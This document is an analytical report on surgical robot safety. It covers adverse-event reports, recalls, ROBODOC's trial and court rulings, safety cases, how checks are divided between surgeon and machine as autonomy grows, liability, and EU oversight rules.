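| Mechanical failure | 23 | 8.7% |
| Software failure | 18 | 6.8% |
| Other | 3 | 1.1% |

More than half of the reports of misplaced screws involved more than one screw. A slipping drill usually spoils one hole, but a bad registration or a turned marker can affect every screw that follows. This suggests that registration or tracking errors caused many of these events, though the reports don't establish it. Of the 163 events, 25 led to another operation, 14 to nerve injury, seven to a tear in the lining around the spinal cord and nerves, and two to bleeding.

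Of the 221 events that involved inaccuracy, teams caught 58, or about a quarter, before placing a screw. Their checks may catch a larger share of errors than this, because surgeons may not think it worth reporting a bad registration that they noticed and redid, and are more likely to report a damaged nerve.

Kirchner and colleagues also found reports on brain systems under a separate product code but left them out of the count. Comparable analyses of brain robots are hard to find. *Contributions of Robotics to the Safety and Efficacy of Invasive Monitoring* states that the first robots for brain surgery, introduced in 1985, often malfunctioned and lacked operational safeguards, but we can infer little about current machines from that history.

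### Why the reports don't give a failure rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = operations × failure rate × share of failures reported

MAUDE provides only the number of reports, which isn't enough to calculate the failure rate. A hundred reports could come from 10,000 operations with a 2% failure rate and half of the failures reported, or from 100,000 operations with a 1% failure rate and a tenth of the failures reported. One incident can also produce several reports.

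Comparing brands has the same problem. Kirchner and colleagues counted 212 events for two Mazor robots and 13 for ExcelsiusGPS, but the failure rates could be the same if surgeons used the Mazor robots about 16 times as often. Kirchner's team thinks market share probably explains the difference in counts.

Even the number of adverse events found depends on how researchers search. Moon, Coccoluto and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse Events Associated With Robotic-Assisted Spine Surgery*, found 236 spine events from January 2018 to December 2021, a period that largely overlaps with Kirchner and colleagues' study. The difference is much larger for hips. Pagani and colleagues' analysis includes 44 hip events, whereas Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 between 2017 and 2021. Hardware failures made up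 55.7% of the larger count, whereas someone who read only the smaller study might think forgotten pins were the main problem with hip robots.

These reports are better for learning what kinds of failure can happen. A hospital can use each one to ask whether its own robot could fail in the same way, such as whether the arm could move unexpectedly while the saw is near a ligament. Researchers have begun to examine newer machines in the same way. *Safety Profile of a Novel Open-Platform Handheld Robotic System* (2026), for example, examines the TMINI knee robot.

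### Recalls and AI-assisted navigation

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a faulty product. The robot often stays in the hospital and gets new software or instructions. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA's database listed 18 software-related recalls of computer-assisted systems for hip and knee replacement. They came from 11 events and affected 4,634 units. The FDA attributed two-thirds of the recalls to the design of the software. A design fault is present in every copy of the software, so a hospital can't assume that its robot is safe because it has worked well so far.

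The most prominent recent reports of injuries concern a navigation system rather than a robot. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of TruDi, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. In 2021, Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi's software. In about the three years before the announcement, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

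In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head. The reported injuries include a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base, and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

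No court had ruled on these claims when the investigation appeared in February 2026, and Reuters could not verify them. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. The number of reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but wider use, more thorough reporting or software changes unrelated to AI could explain the increase. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need the number of operations with each software version and the recorded instrument positions from the injured patients' operations.

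The same investigation cites research linking 60 AI-enabled medical devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of FDA authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The research covered AI devices of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often surgical robots go wrong. The early recalls are still a reason for hospitals to watch a new system particularly closely in its first year.

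### What ROBODOC's failures in Germany taught

About 10,000 patients in Germany had hip operations with ROBODOC between 1994 and 2004, according to *Robodoc* (Caetano da Rosa, 2007). The robot milled a cavity in the thigh bone for the implant, and doctors hoped a closer fit would make the implant last longer.

*Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reports a randomised trial of 154 patients. The robot did well by the usual measurements. After robotic surgery, the implants were straighter in the bone and leg lengths differed by an average of 0.18 cm, compared with 0.96 cm after manual surgery.

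But surgeons had to finish 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%) by hand because the system failed. Among the other 61 patients, 11 had a dislocated hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Leaving out the 13 failed cases could have distorted this comparison, but even if none of those patients had a dislocation, the robotic group's rate would be 15%, compared with about 4% in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp, while none of the manual group did for those reasons. In each of these operations, the surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the hip.

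The robot had cut the bone accurately, and Honl and colleagues blamed the dislocations on muscle damage, which an X-ray of the implant can't show. CASPAR had a similar problem. In one study, 61% of its patients had a sign of weak hip muscles, compared with 26% after conventional surgery. Surgeons checking the final result therefore also have to check any tissue that the tool, its shaft or the wider opening could have harmed on the way to the bone.

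Reviewing individual complaints about the Robodoc surgical robot didn't reveal the higher complication rates that published studies pointed to. *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc®* (2005), a review for German health insurers, examined 44 malpractice claims and found only complications that can follow any hip replacement. A dislocated hip looks the same whether a robot or a surgeon milled the bone, so reviewers could recognise an excess of dislocations only by comparing groups of patients. The review recommended an early warning system for new procedures.

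The milling also caused problems. *Evidence for robots* cites a series of ROBODOC operations with technical complications in 9.3% of cases, including interrupted milling that required a new registration, cracks in the thigh bone, and damage to the hip socket.

Caetano da Rosa reports that around 200 German cases were pending by 2007. Some clinics had settled, but no court had ruled against a clinic. The leading judgment concerned a woman whose operation in 1995 took five and a half hours and left her with a damaged nerve, although the implant was exactly in place. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, upheld the finding that the surgeon had made no error (*VI ZR 323/04*, 2006). It held that doctors using such a new method must tell patients clearly that it may carry unknown risks, and that her doctors had not done so. She still lost, because they had warned her about nerve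 damage, the risk that occurred.

The judgment concerned one patient's claim and what doctors could have known in 1995, eight years before the randomised trial appeared, so it doesn't show that ROBODOC was safe. Its clearest lesson for surgeons using a new autonomous robot now is that listing the known risks is not enough for consent.

### What to record in each case

ROBODOC saved the shape of each planned cavity and the path of its cutter. Investigators can use such a log to check whether the robot followed its plan, but not whether the registration was right or the cutter tore a tendon. They need records from every stage to trace a failure.

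| Record | What to keep | What it can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The scan, outlines and approved plan, with every later change and who made it | Whether the robot was following a bad plan |
| Registration and tracking | The method, points, error figure, landmark and checkpoint readings, and any loss of tracking, with times | When the system stopped matching the patient |
| Overrides | Ignored warnings, changed limits, stops and switches to manual surgery, with the reason | Whether someone had noticed a problem |
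| Motion log | Commanded and measured positions, tool speed, forces and software version | Whether the arm did what the software told it to do |
| Final measurement | The robot's own reading and at least one independent measurement | How far the result was from the plan |
| Patient | Bleeding, damage to soft tissue, a full count of pins and checkpoints, and later complications | Harm that measurements of the bone can't show |

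Suppose a scan shows that the fourth of six screws is 3 mm too close to the spinal canal. The plan and the arm are unlikely causes if the plan has the screw in the middle of the pedicle and the motion log shows the guide within 0.3 mm of its commanded position. If a landmark check was good before the third screw but 3 mm off after the fourth, a marker or vertebra probably moved between the two checks, so the third screw needs a closer look too. If both checks were good, the drill more likely slipped or bent. Without the times and readings, the hospital and the manufacturer could disagree about the cause and have no way to settle it.

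The clocks on the robot, camera and scanner must be synchronized so that investigators can put events in order. The hospital should make sure it can read the full log itself, because otherwise the manufacturer may be the only one able to interpret evidence about its own product. It makes sense to write this access into the purchase contract and to export the log after each operation, before an update deletes it or new data overwrites it on a full disk.

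Hospitals should keep these records for uneventful operations too. Because they know how many operations they have done, they can then calculate the failure rates that MAUDE can't provide. If a checkpoint fails in 4 of 200 operations, the rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. If three of those four failures followed the same software update, the hospital has a good reason to stop using that version and call the manufacturer, even if no patient has been hurt.

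## Dividing the checks between surgeon and machine as autonomy grows

Each check covers only some of the faults that can injure a patient, so a hospital also needs an argument that together they are good enough. Engineers make this argument in a safety case, which links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the idea grew out of industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire in 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire in 1988. It has since spread to railways, aviation and medicine.

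### A safety case for one screw

Nobody can prove that a robot-drilled pedicle screw will never injure a nerve, so a usable safety claim needs a limit and conditions. The claim might be that fewer than 1 screw in 1,000 injures a nerve when a named robot, running a named software version, drills in the lower back. Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way to draw a safety case, puts the main claim at the top, splits it into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. The table does this for the pedicle screw claim.

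| Sub-claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The planned path stays inside the pedicle | The surgeon's review of the scan; tests of the planning software | In one test, 10 of 438 software-planned screws broke through the wall |
| Registration puts the plan in the right place on the right vertebra | An average error of 1.2 mm with a scan taken on the table; a landmark check | The average leaves out failures of up to 28 mm |
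| The match holds until drilling ends | A landmark check before each screw | Movement between vertebrae hid 0.6–1.5 mm of error in a cadaver's neck |
| The drill follows the guide | Drilling tests on plastic bone | The arm's sensors can't detect a bent drill |
| The drill stops before it enters the canal | A conductivity sensor worked in 51 of 51 drillings | The bone came from pigs |
| The team finds a bad screw before closing | A new scan; nerve monitoring | The screw may already have injured the nerve |

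This evidence comes from several different robots. A real safety case would need results for the robot in question.

The plan, registration, tracking and drilling must all be right for the screw to be placed correctly. Suppose each is right for 99% of screws, an invented figure, and their failures are independent. All four would then be right for 0.99⁴, or about 96%, of screws, leaving about 39 in 1,000 with an error. The breach sensor is a backup. If it missed 5.7% of these, the highest rate compatible with the pig results, about 2 screws in 1,000 would get past it. Not every such screw would injure a nerve, so the claim of fewer than 1 injury in 1,000 would be borderline. The claim therefore depends heavily on the sensor, which researchers have tested on a robot only in animal bone.

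Registration, together with the tracking that keeps it accurate, is probably the weakest point. The robot uses the same registration to aim the guide, place the motion boundary and draw the virtual screw. If the registration is 3 mm off, all three are 3 mm off and still agree with one another, so they are not independent safeguards, though they may look separate on a diagram.

Engineers look for such shared causes through dependent failure analysis. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists this among the methods used in a case study from mining. Its case study of human–robot teams describes checking simulations against physical experiments, which is still an open problem beyond narrowly defined tasks. For the screw, engineers would first assume that a marker has turned on its pin, then exclude all evidence that relies on the marker. The conductivity sensor, the new scan and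 the nerve monitoring would remain.

A safety case can also go out of date. A new drill bit may bend more than the old one, and a software update may invalidate the registration tests. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a tool that turns the results of mathematical checks into a safety argument, so that engineers don't have to rewrite it by hand after each change. This could work well for a proof about a motion boundary, but it wouldn't help if a hospital changed its scanner settings and nobody told the manufacturer.

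### Why a second check may add little

Suppose software misses 10% of faulty registrations and the surgeon misses 30%. Out of 1,000 faulty registrations, the software misses 100. The number that get past both depends on how many of those 100 the surgeon also misses:

missed by both = missed by software × share of those that the surgeon also misses

If the software misses 10% of faults and the surgeon misses 30%, then 3% get past both, provided their errors are independent. But if the surgeon misses every fault the software misses, 10% get past both and the surgeon's check adds nothing.

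| How the errors are related | Surgeon misses, out of the software's 100 | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon catches everything the software misses | 0 | 0% |
| Independent | 30 | 3% |
| Partly shared | 60 | 6% |
| The surgeon misses everything the software misses | 100 | 10% |

The surgeon's overall miss rate is 30% in every row. A hospital therefore can't work out how safe the combination is from separate accuracy figures for the software and the surgeon. Someone has to test both on the same faults and count those that both miss.

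Making the surgeon's and the software's checks more independent can catch more faults than improving one of them. If the software misses 10% of faults and the surgeon misses all the same ones, halving the software's misses lowers the share missed by both from 10% to 5%. Giving the surgeon an independent check that misses 30% of faults lowers it to 3%, even if the software stays the same.

When software and a surgeon check the same X-ray overlay, both have little information about depth, so they tend to miss the same faults. A second X-ray from another angle would help both. Touching a landmark gives the surgeon different information, although it still relies on the marker. The guide's position and the conductivity sensor provide largely independent checks, but neither will detect a drill path that runs down the middle of the wrong vertebra, so the team has to count the vertebrae.

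A surgeon who sees the software's green tick before looking at the overlay may look less carefully. It would be better to record the surgeon's judgement before showing the software's result.

Requiring both the surgeon and the software to accept a registration means rejecting more good ones, because each will reject some. People beside the robot in the mock operating room rejected about 23% of good registrations, on the more favourable reading of the results. If software independently rejected 5% of good registrations, the two together would reject 1 − (0.77 × 0.95), or about 27%. A team that had to start again each time would soon find ways around the rule. When the surgeon and software disagree, the team could instead do a third check, such as another X-ray, and register again only if that check failed too.

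### Who checks what at each level

As a robot does more by itself, surgeons lose some of the information they use to check it. The table shows a suggested way to divide the checks between surgeon and machine at autonomy Levels 1 to 5.

| Level | What a person can still check | What must be automatic | What must move to testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistance | The plan, landmarks, the feel of the tool, the result | The motion boundary; stopping when tracking is lost | The accuracy of the arm and boundary |
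| 2, a set task | The plan, a landmark before each start, the tool's position above the bone, the result | Also breach detection, speed limits and detection of a moved marker | Also stopping distances and how often the task fails |
| 3, proposing a strategy | Whether the chosen plan suits the patient; the same pauses as at Level 2 | Also a check that the robot is following the approved plan | Also the quality of the plans, including for unusual anatomy |
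| 4, making decisions | Whether to operate, the limits on the robot, exceptions, the result | Also recognising when the operation has departed from its assumptions, then stopping safely | Also the robot's decisions across thousands of cases |
| 5, a whole operation | The result and the records | Every check during the operation | Also recovery from faults with nobody there to help |

Most hospitals are still near the top of this table. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* describes Mako, Mazor and ROSA as keeping a human in control, with limited automation of particular tasks.

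Level 2 brings the most urgent change, because a moving drill can cross a thin wall of bone before a watching surgeon reacts. At Level 3, the surgeon can reject a bad plan but may not realise that the software has left out a better one. Testers have to check for such omissions beforehand by comparing the software's options with plans that surgeons made without seeing those options. At Level 4, the robot may change the plan faster than anyone can review it, so the surgeon's approval has to cover a range of permitted plans.

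Moving a check from the surgeon to the testing stage sharply increases the testing needed. Suppose a hospital will accept harm in 1 operation in 1,000, and a surgeon catches 70% of the robot's faults before they do harm. The robot can then have a fault in 1 operation in 300, and about 900 operations without a fault would be enough to show this with 95% confidence. If the surgeon can no longer catch any faults, the robot has to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000 alone, which takes about 3,000 fault-free operations to show. A manufacturer that removes the surgeon's check should therefore have to present much more evidence than it did for the supervised version.

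*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) points out that staff will still position the patient and choose the machine's settings even at the highest levels of autonomy. If a nurse places the camera badly, the robot's automatic checks have to detect the effect on tracking.

### Approving every cut or setting limits

Some steps can't be undone, which is the main argument for having a surgeon approve each of them. The tool is still before a cut, so the surgeon has time to think and doesn't need to react quickly. Pausing before each cut adds little time to a knee replacement. Approval also keeps the surgeon, who is responsible for the operation, informed about what the robot is about to do.

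The opposing view is that people can't keep checking carefully when almost everything they approve is right. A surgeon who performs 150 knee replacements a year would approve 900 cuts. If a serious fault occurs in 1 operation in 1,000, that surgeon approves about 6,000 cuts for every operation with a fault. After the first few hundred, approving them could easily become a habit. On this view, the surgeon should set limits before the operation and deal with exceptions. The robot might continue by itself unless two markers on one bone shifted by more than 1 mm relative to each other, or the drill met hard bone where the plan showed soft bone.

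Having the surgeon respond to exceptions is a good use of their attention, but it catches only faults the robot can detect. If the registration was wrong from the start, the markers won't shift and the robot may report nothing unusual. A surgeon who waits for an alert would then miss the fault, but touching a landmark before each cut could reveal it.

Much of the disagreement is about what the surgeon has to do to give approval. Pressing a button under a picture of the planned cut adds no information, so it is a formality from the first day. Touching a landmark before approving is a real check, even if the surgeon is bored. When there are only a few large steps, such as six knee cuts or eight pedicle screws, it seems best to require a physical check and approval for each one. A milling robot makes far too many passes for this, and the experimental ArthroCut system issues commands too quickly.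 With such robots, the surgeon can approve a region of bone and a set of limits, then check the surface before the robot starts on the next region.

A hospital can test whether its surgeons have started approving without checking. In rehearsals, it can shift the registration on one plastic knee in twenty and count how many of these errors surgeons approve. In real operations, it can use the log to see how long each approval took and whether the pointer touched the bone first.

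### Who answers for an injury

Surgeons remain ultimately responsible for the patient's safety and the outcome. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* warns that decisions from an AI model could weaken surgeons' authority and leave a team unsure who is in charge. Surgeons could then be responsible for decisions that another person or the model made.

In the iRobotSurgeon survey, published as *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (2022), Jamjoom and colleagues asked the public to read five stories in which a patient came to harm and choose who was most responsible. During 2020, 2,191 people from 78 countries completed the survey.

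| What happened | Most common answer |
|---|---|
| A surgeon operating a robot remotely cut a major vessel | Surgeon, 67.6% |
| A robotic telescope gave the surgeon the wrong position for a vessel | Manufacturer, 69.6% |
| A supervised robot put a spinal screw in the wrong place, despite a correct plan | Manufacturer, 63.4% |
| A robot replaced a hip as planned, but the patient's pain got worse | Surgeon, 45.6% |
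| A robot using a technique it had devised couldn't manage a complication | Manufacturer, 36.7% |

In the last story, 33.4% blamed the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. Jamjoom and colleagues think the blame placed on surgeons in the last two stories supports the idea of a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

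The survey supports this only weakly. The surgeon had recommended the hip replacement and, in the final story, had referred the patient, so people may have blamed the surgeon for those decisions. The hip robot also worked as intended. People seem to have responded at least as much to a technical fault as to the level of autonomy. In both stories where a device clearly malfunctioned, about two-thirds blamed the manufacturer, even though the surgeon was operating in one and supervising in the other.

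The spinal story also told respondents that an investigation had cleared the surgeon's programming, a finding that real patients often lack. Without a log of the plan, registration and motion, nobody could have established this, and more people might have blamed the surgeon. The sample wasn't representative, because the team recruited through social media and paid some respondents $1 each. Respondents who worked in healthcare were slightly more likely to blame the surgeon.

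There are good reasons to move more liability to manufacturers as robots take over more of the work. Only the manufacturer can correct a design fault in the software, and it can do so in every copy. It often controls the logs as well. Making surgeons pay for faults they had no way to detect wouldn't prevent further injuries.

But a manufacturer can't make a surgeon touch a landmark or a hospital replace a worn drill bit. If manufacturers paid for everything, surgeons and hospitals would have less reason to do these things well. Manufacturers might also respond by adding warnings. The American learned intermediary doctrine limits a patient's ability to recover money from a manufacturer that gave the doctor adequate information about the risks. This makes sense when the doctor can act on the information. But a general warning that tracking may be inaccurate is much less useful to a surgeon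 who is watching a robot cut and can't measure the error.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose dividing responsibility in advance through "Robo-Terms", modelled on Incoterms, the standard trade terms that set out which party is responsible at each stage of a shipment. For a spine robot, the manufacturer might be responsible for the tracking software, the hospital for maintaining the camera, and the surgeon for checking a landmark before each screw. If a screw ended up 3 mm off, investigators would be able to tell from the log which duty had not been met. The terms would be harder to apply when two small failures combined, such as a slightly dirty marker and a hurried landmark check. Even so, writing them would force the hospital and manufacturer to notice any check that neither had taken on.

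### What the law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed oversight rules. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as amended this July. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

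Article 14 doesn't require a surgeon to approve every irreversible step, so a manufacturer could try to comply either by requiring such approvals or by setting limits on the robot. The article requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, so it doesn't require two surgeons to check a robot's plan.

Other articles would give hospitals useful evidence, all of which they could ask for now. These articles require providers to test against measures and probability thresholds set beforehand, build in automatic logs, and state the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it.

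It can't yet insist on this under the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new date when the rules start to apply to high-risk AI built into regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* puts the earlier date for medical devices at 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes partly to delays in preparing technical standards and national systems for assessing products. The law also has a grace period for some systems already on the market, so older robots may remain outside these rules after 2028.

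The rules could change again before then. Industry groups wanted AI in medical devices to come under device law alone. Lawmakers refused, but they moved machinery out of most of the AI Act's direct requirements, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Commission can limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. Taylor Wessing notes that a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

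The Act covers AI, so it may also leave out a robot that mills a fixed cavity using conventional software, even though a surgeon supervising that robot has much the same difficulty noticing a moved marker.

In the United States, the FDA has cleared robots that the surgeon controls continuously and some that work under supervision, such as TSolution One. The agency regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, so hospitals, professional bodies and courts largely decide how closely a surgeon must watch. In Great Britain, surgical robots come under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and the AI Act doesn't apply. But NHS standards in England have long required safety cases for health IT systems, so many hospitals there already have staff who can write and question them.

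### Zimmer Biomet's Surgeon-Guided Autonomy

Surgeon-Guided Autonomy is Zimmer Biomet's attempt to divide this work. The company introduced it on 6 November 2026 at a meeting of hip and knee surgeons, and two of its executives explained it in Las Vegas 11 days later. Health Data Management reports that it has three stages. First, software uses patient information to simulate options for the operation. Equipment then helps with defined tasks under the surgeon's supervision. Finally, data from the patient's recovery show whether progress is normal and help guide later plans.

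The surgeon would still choose the plan, judge the ligaments and soft tissue during the operation, and supervise the equipment. Shawn St. Pierre, who heads the company's robotics marketing, compared the surgeon to an airline pilot. He asked who in the audience would board a plane without a pilot, and no one raised a hand. The comparison explains why patients want a surgeon present, but not what the surgeon should check or how often.

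The company's promise to transfer the burden and never the judgement is also harder to keep than it sounds. Jonathan Vigdorchik, its chief science officer, has performed about 10,000 operations. When he plans the next one, he is "literally just trying to remember" how similar patients did. Software could clearly help, but deciding which earlier patients count as similar is also a judgement. If the software shows ten similar patients and leaves out three who did badly, it has already partly made the surgeon's choice.

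Linking the stages could also make the checks less independent. If the simulation, the robot and the final measurement all use one bone model, an outline that is 2 mm too large will affect all three, and the database may record an inaccurate cut as accurate. Recovery data could be a safeguard, because a patient's pain and walking don't depend on the robot's registration. If knees planned with a new software version were slower to straighten, the company might discover a fault that every measurement in the operating room had missed. That would be too late for those patients, and many things besides the cut affect how someone walks.

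The Las Vegas presentation did not show a single system that carries out all three stages. The name Surgeon-Guided Autonomy could apply to both versions of the company's mBôs robot, although the surgeon advances the saw in one and only watches it in the other. A surgeon considering either version would learn less from the name than from asking whether the robot stops before each cut, what it shows when it stops, and whether any of that information comes from outside its own registration.
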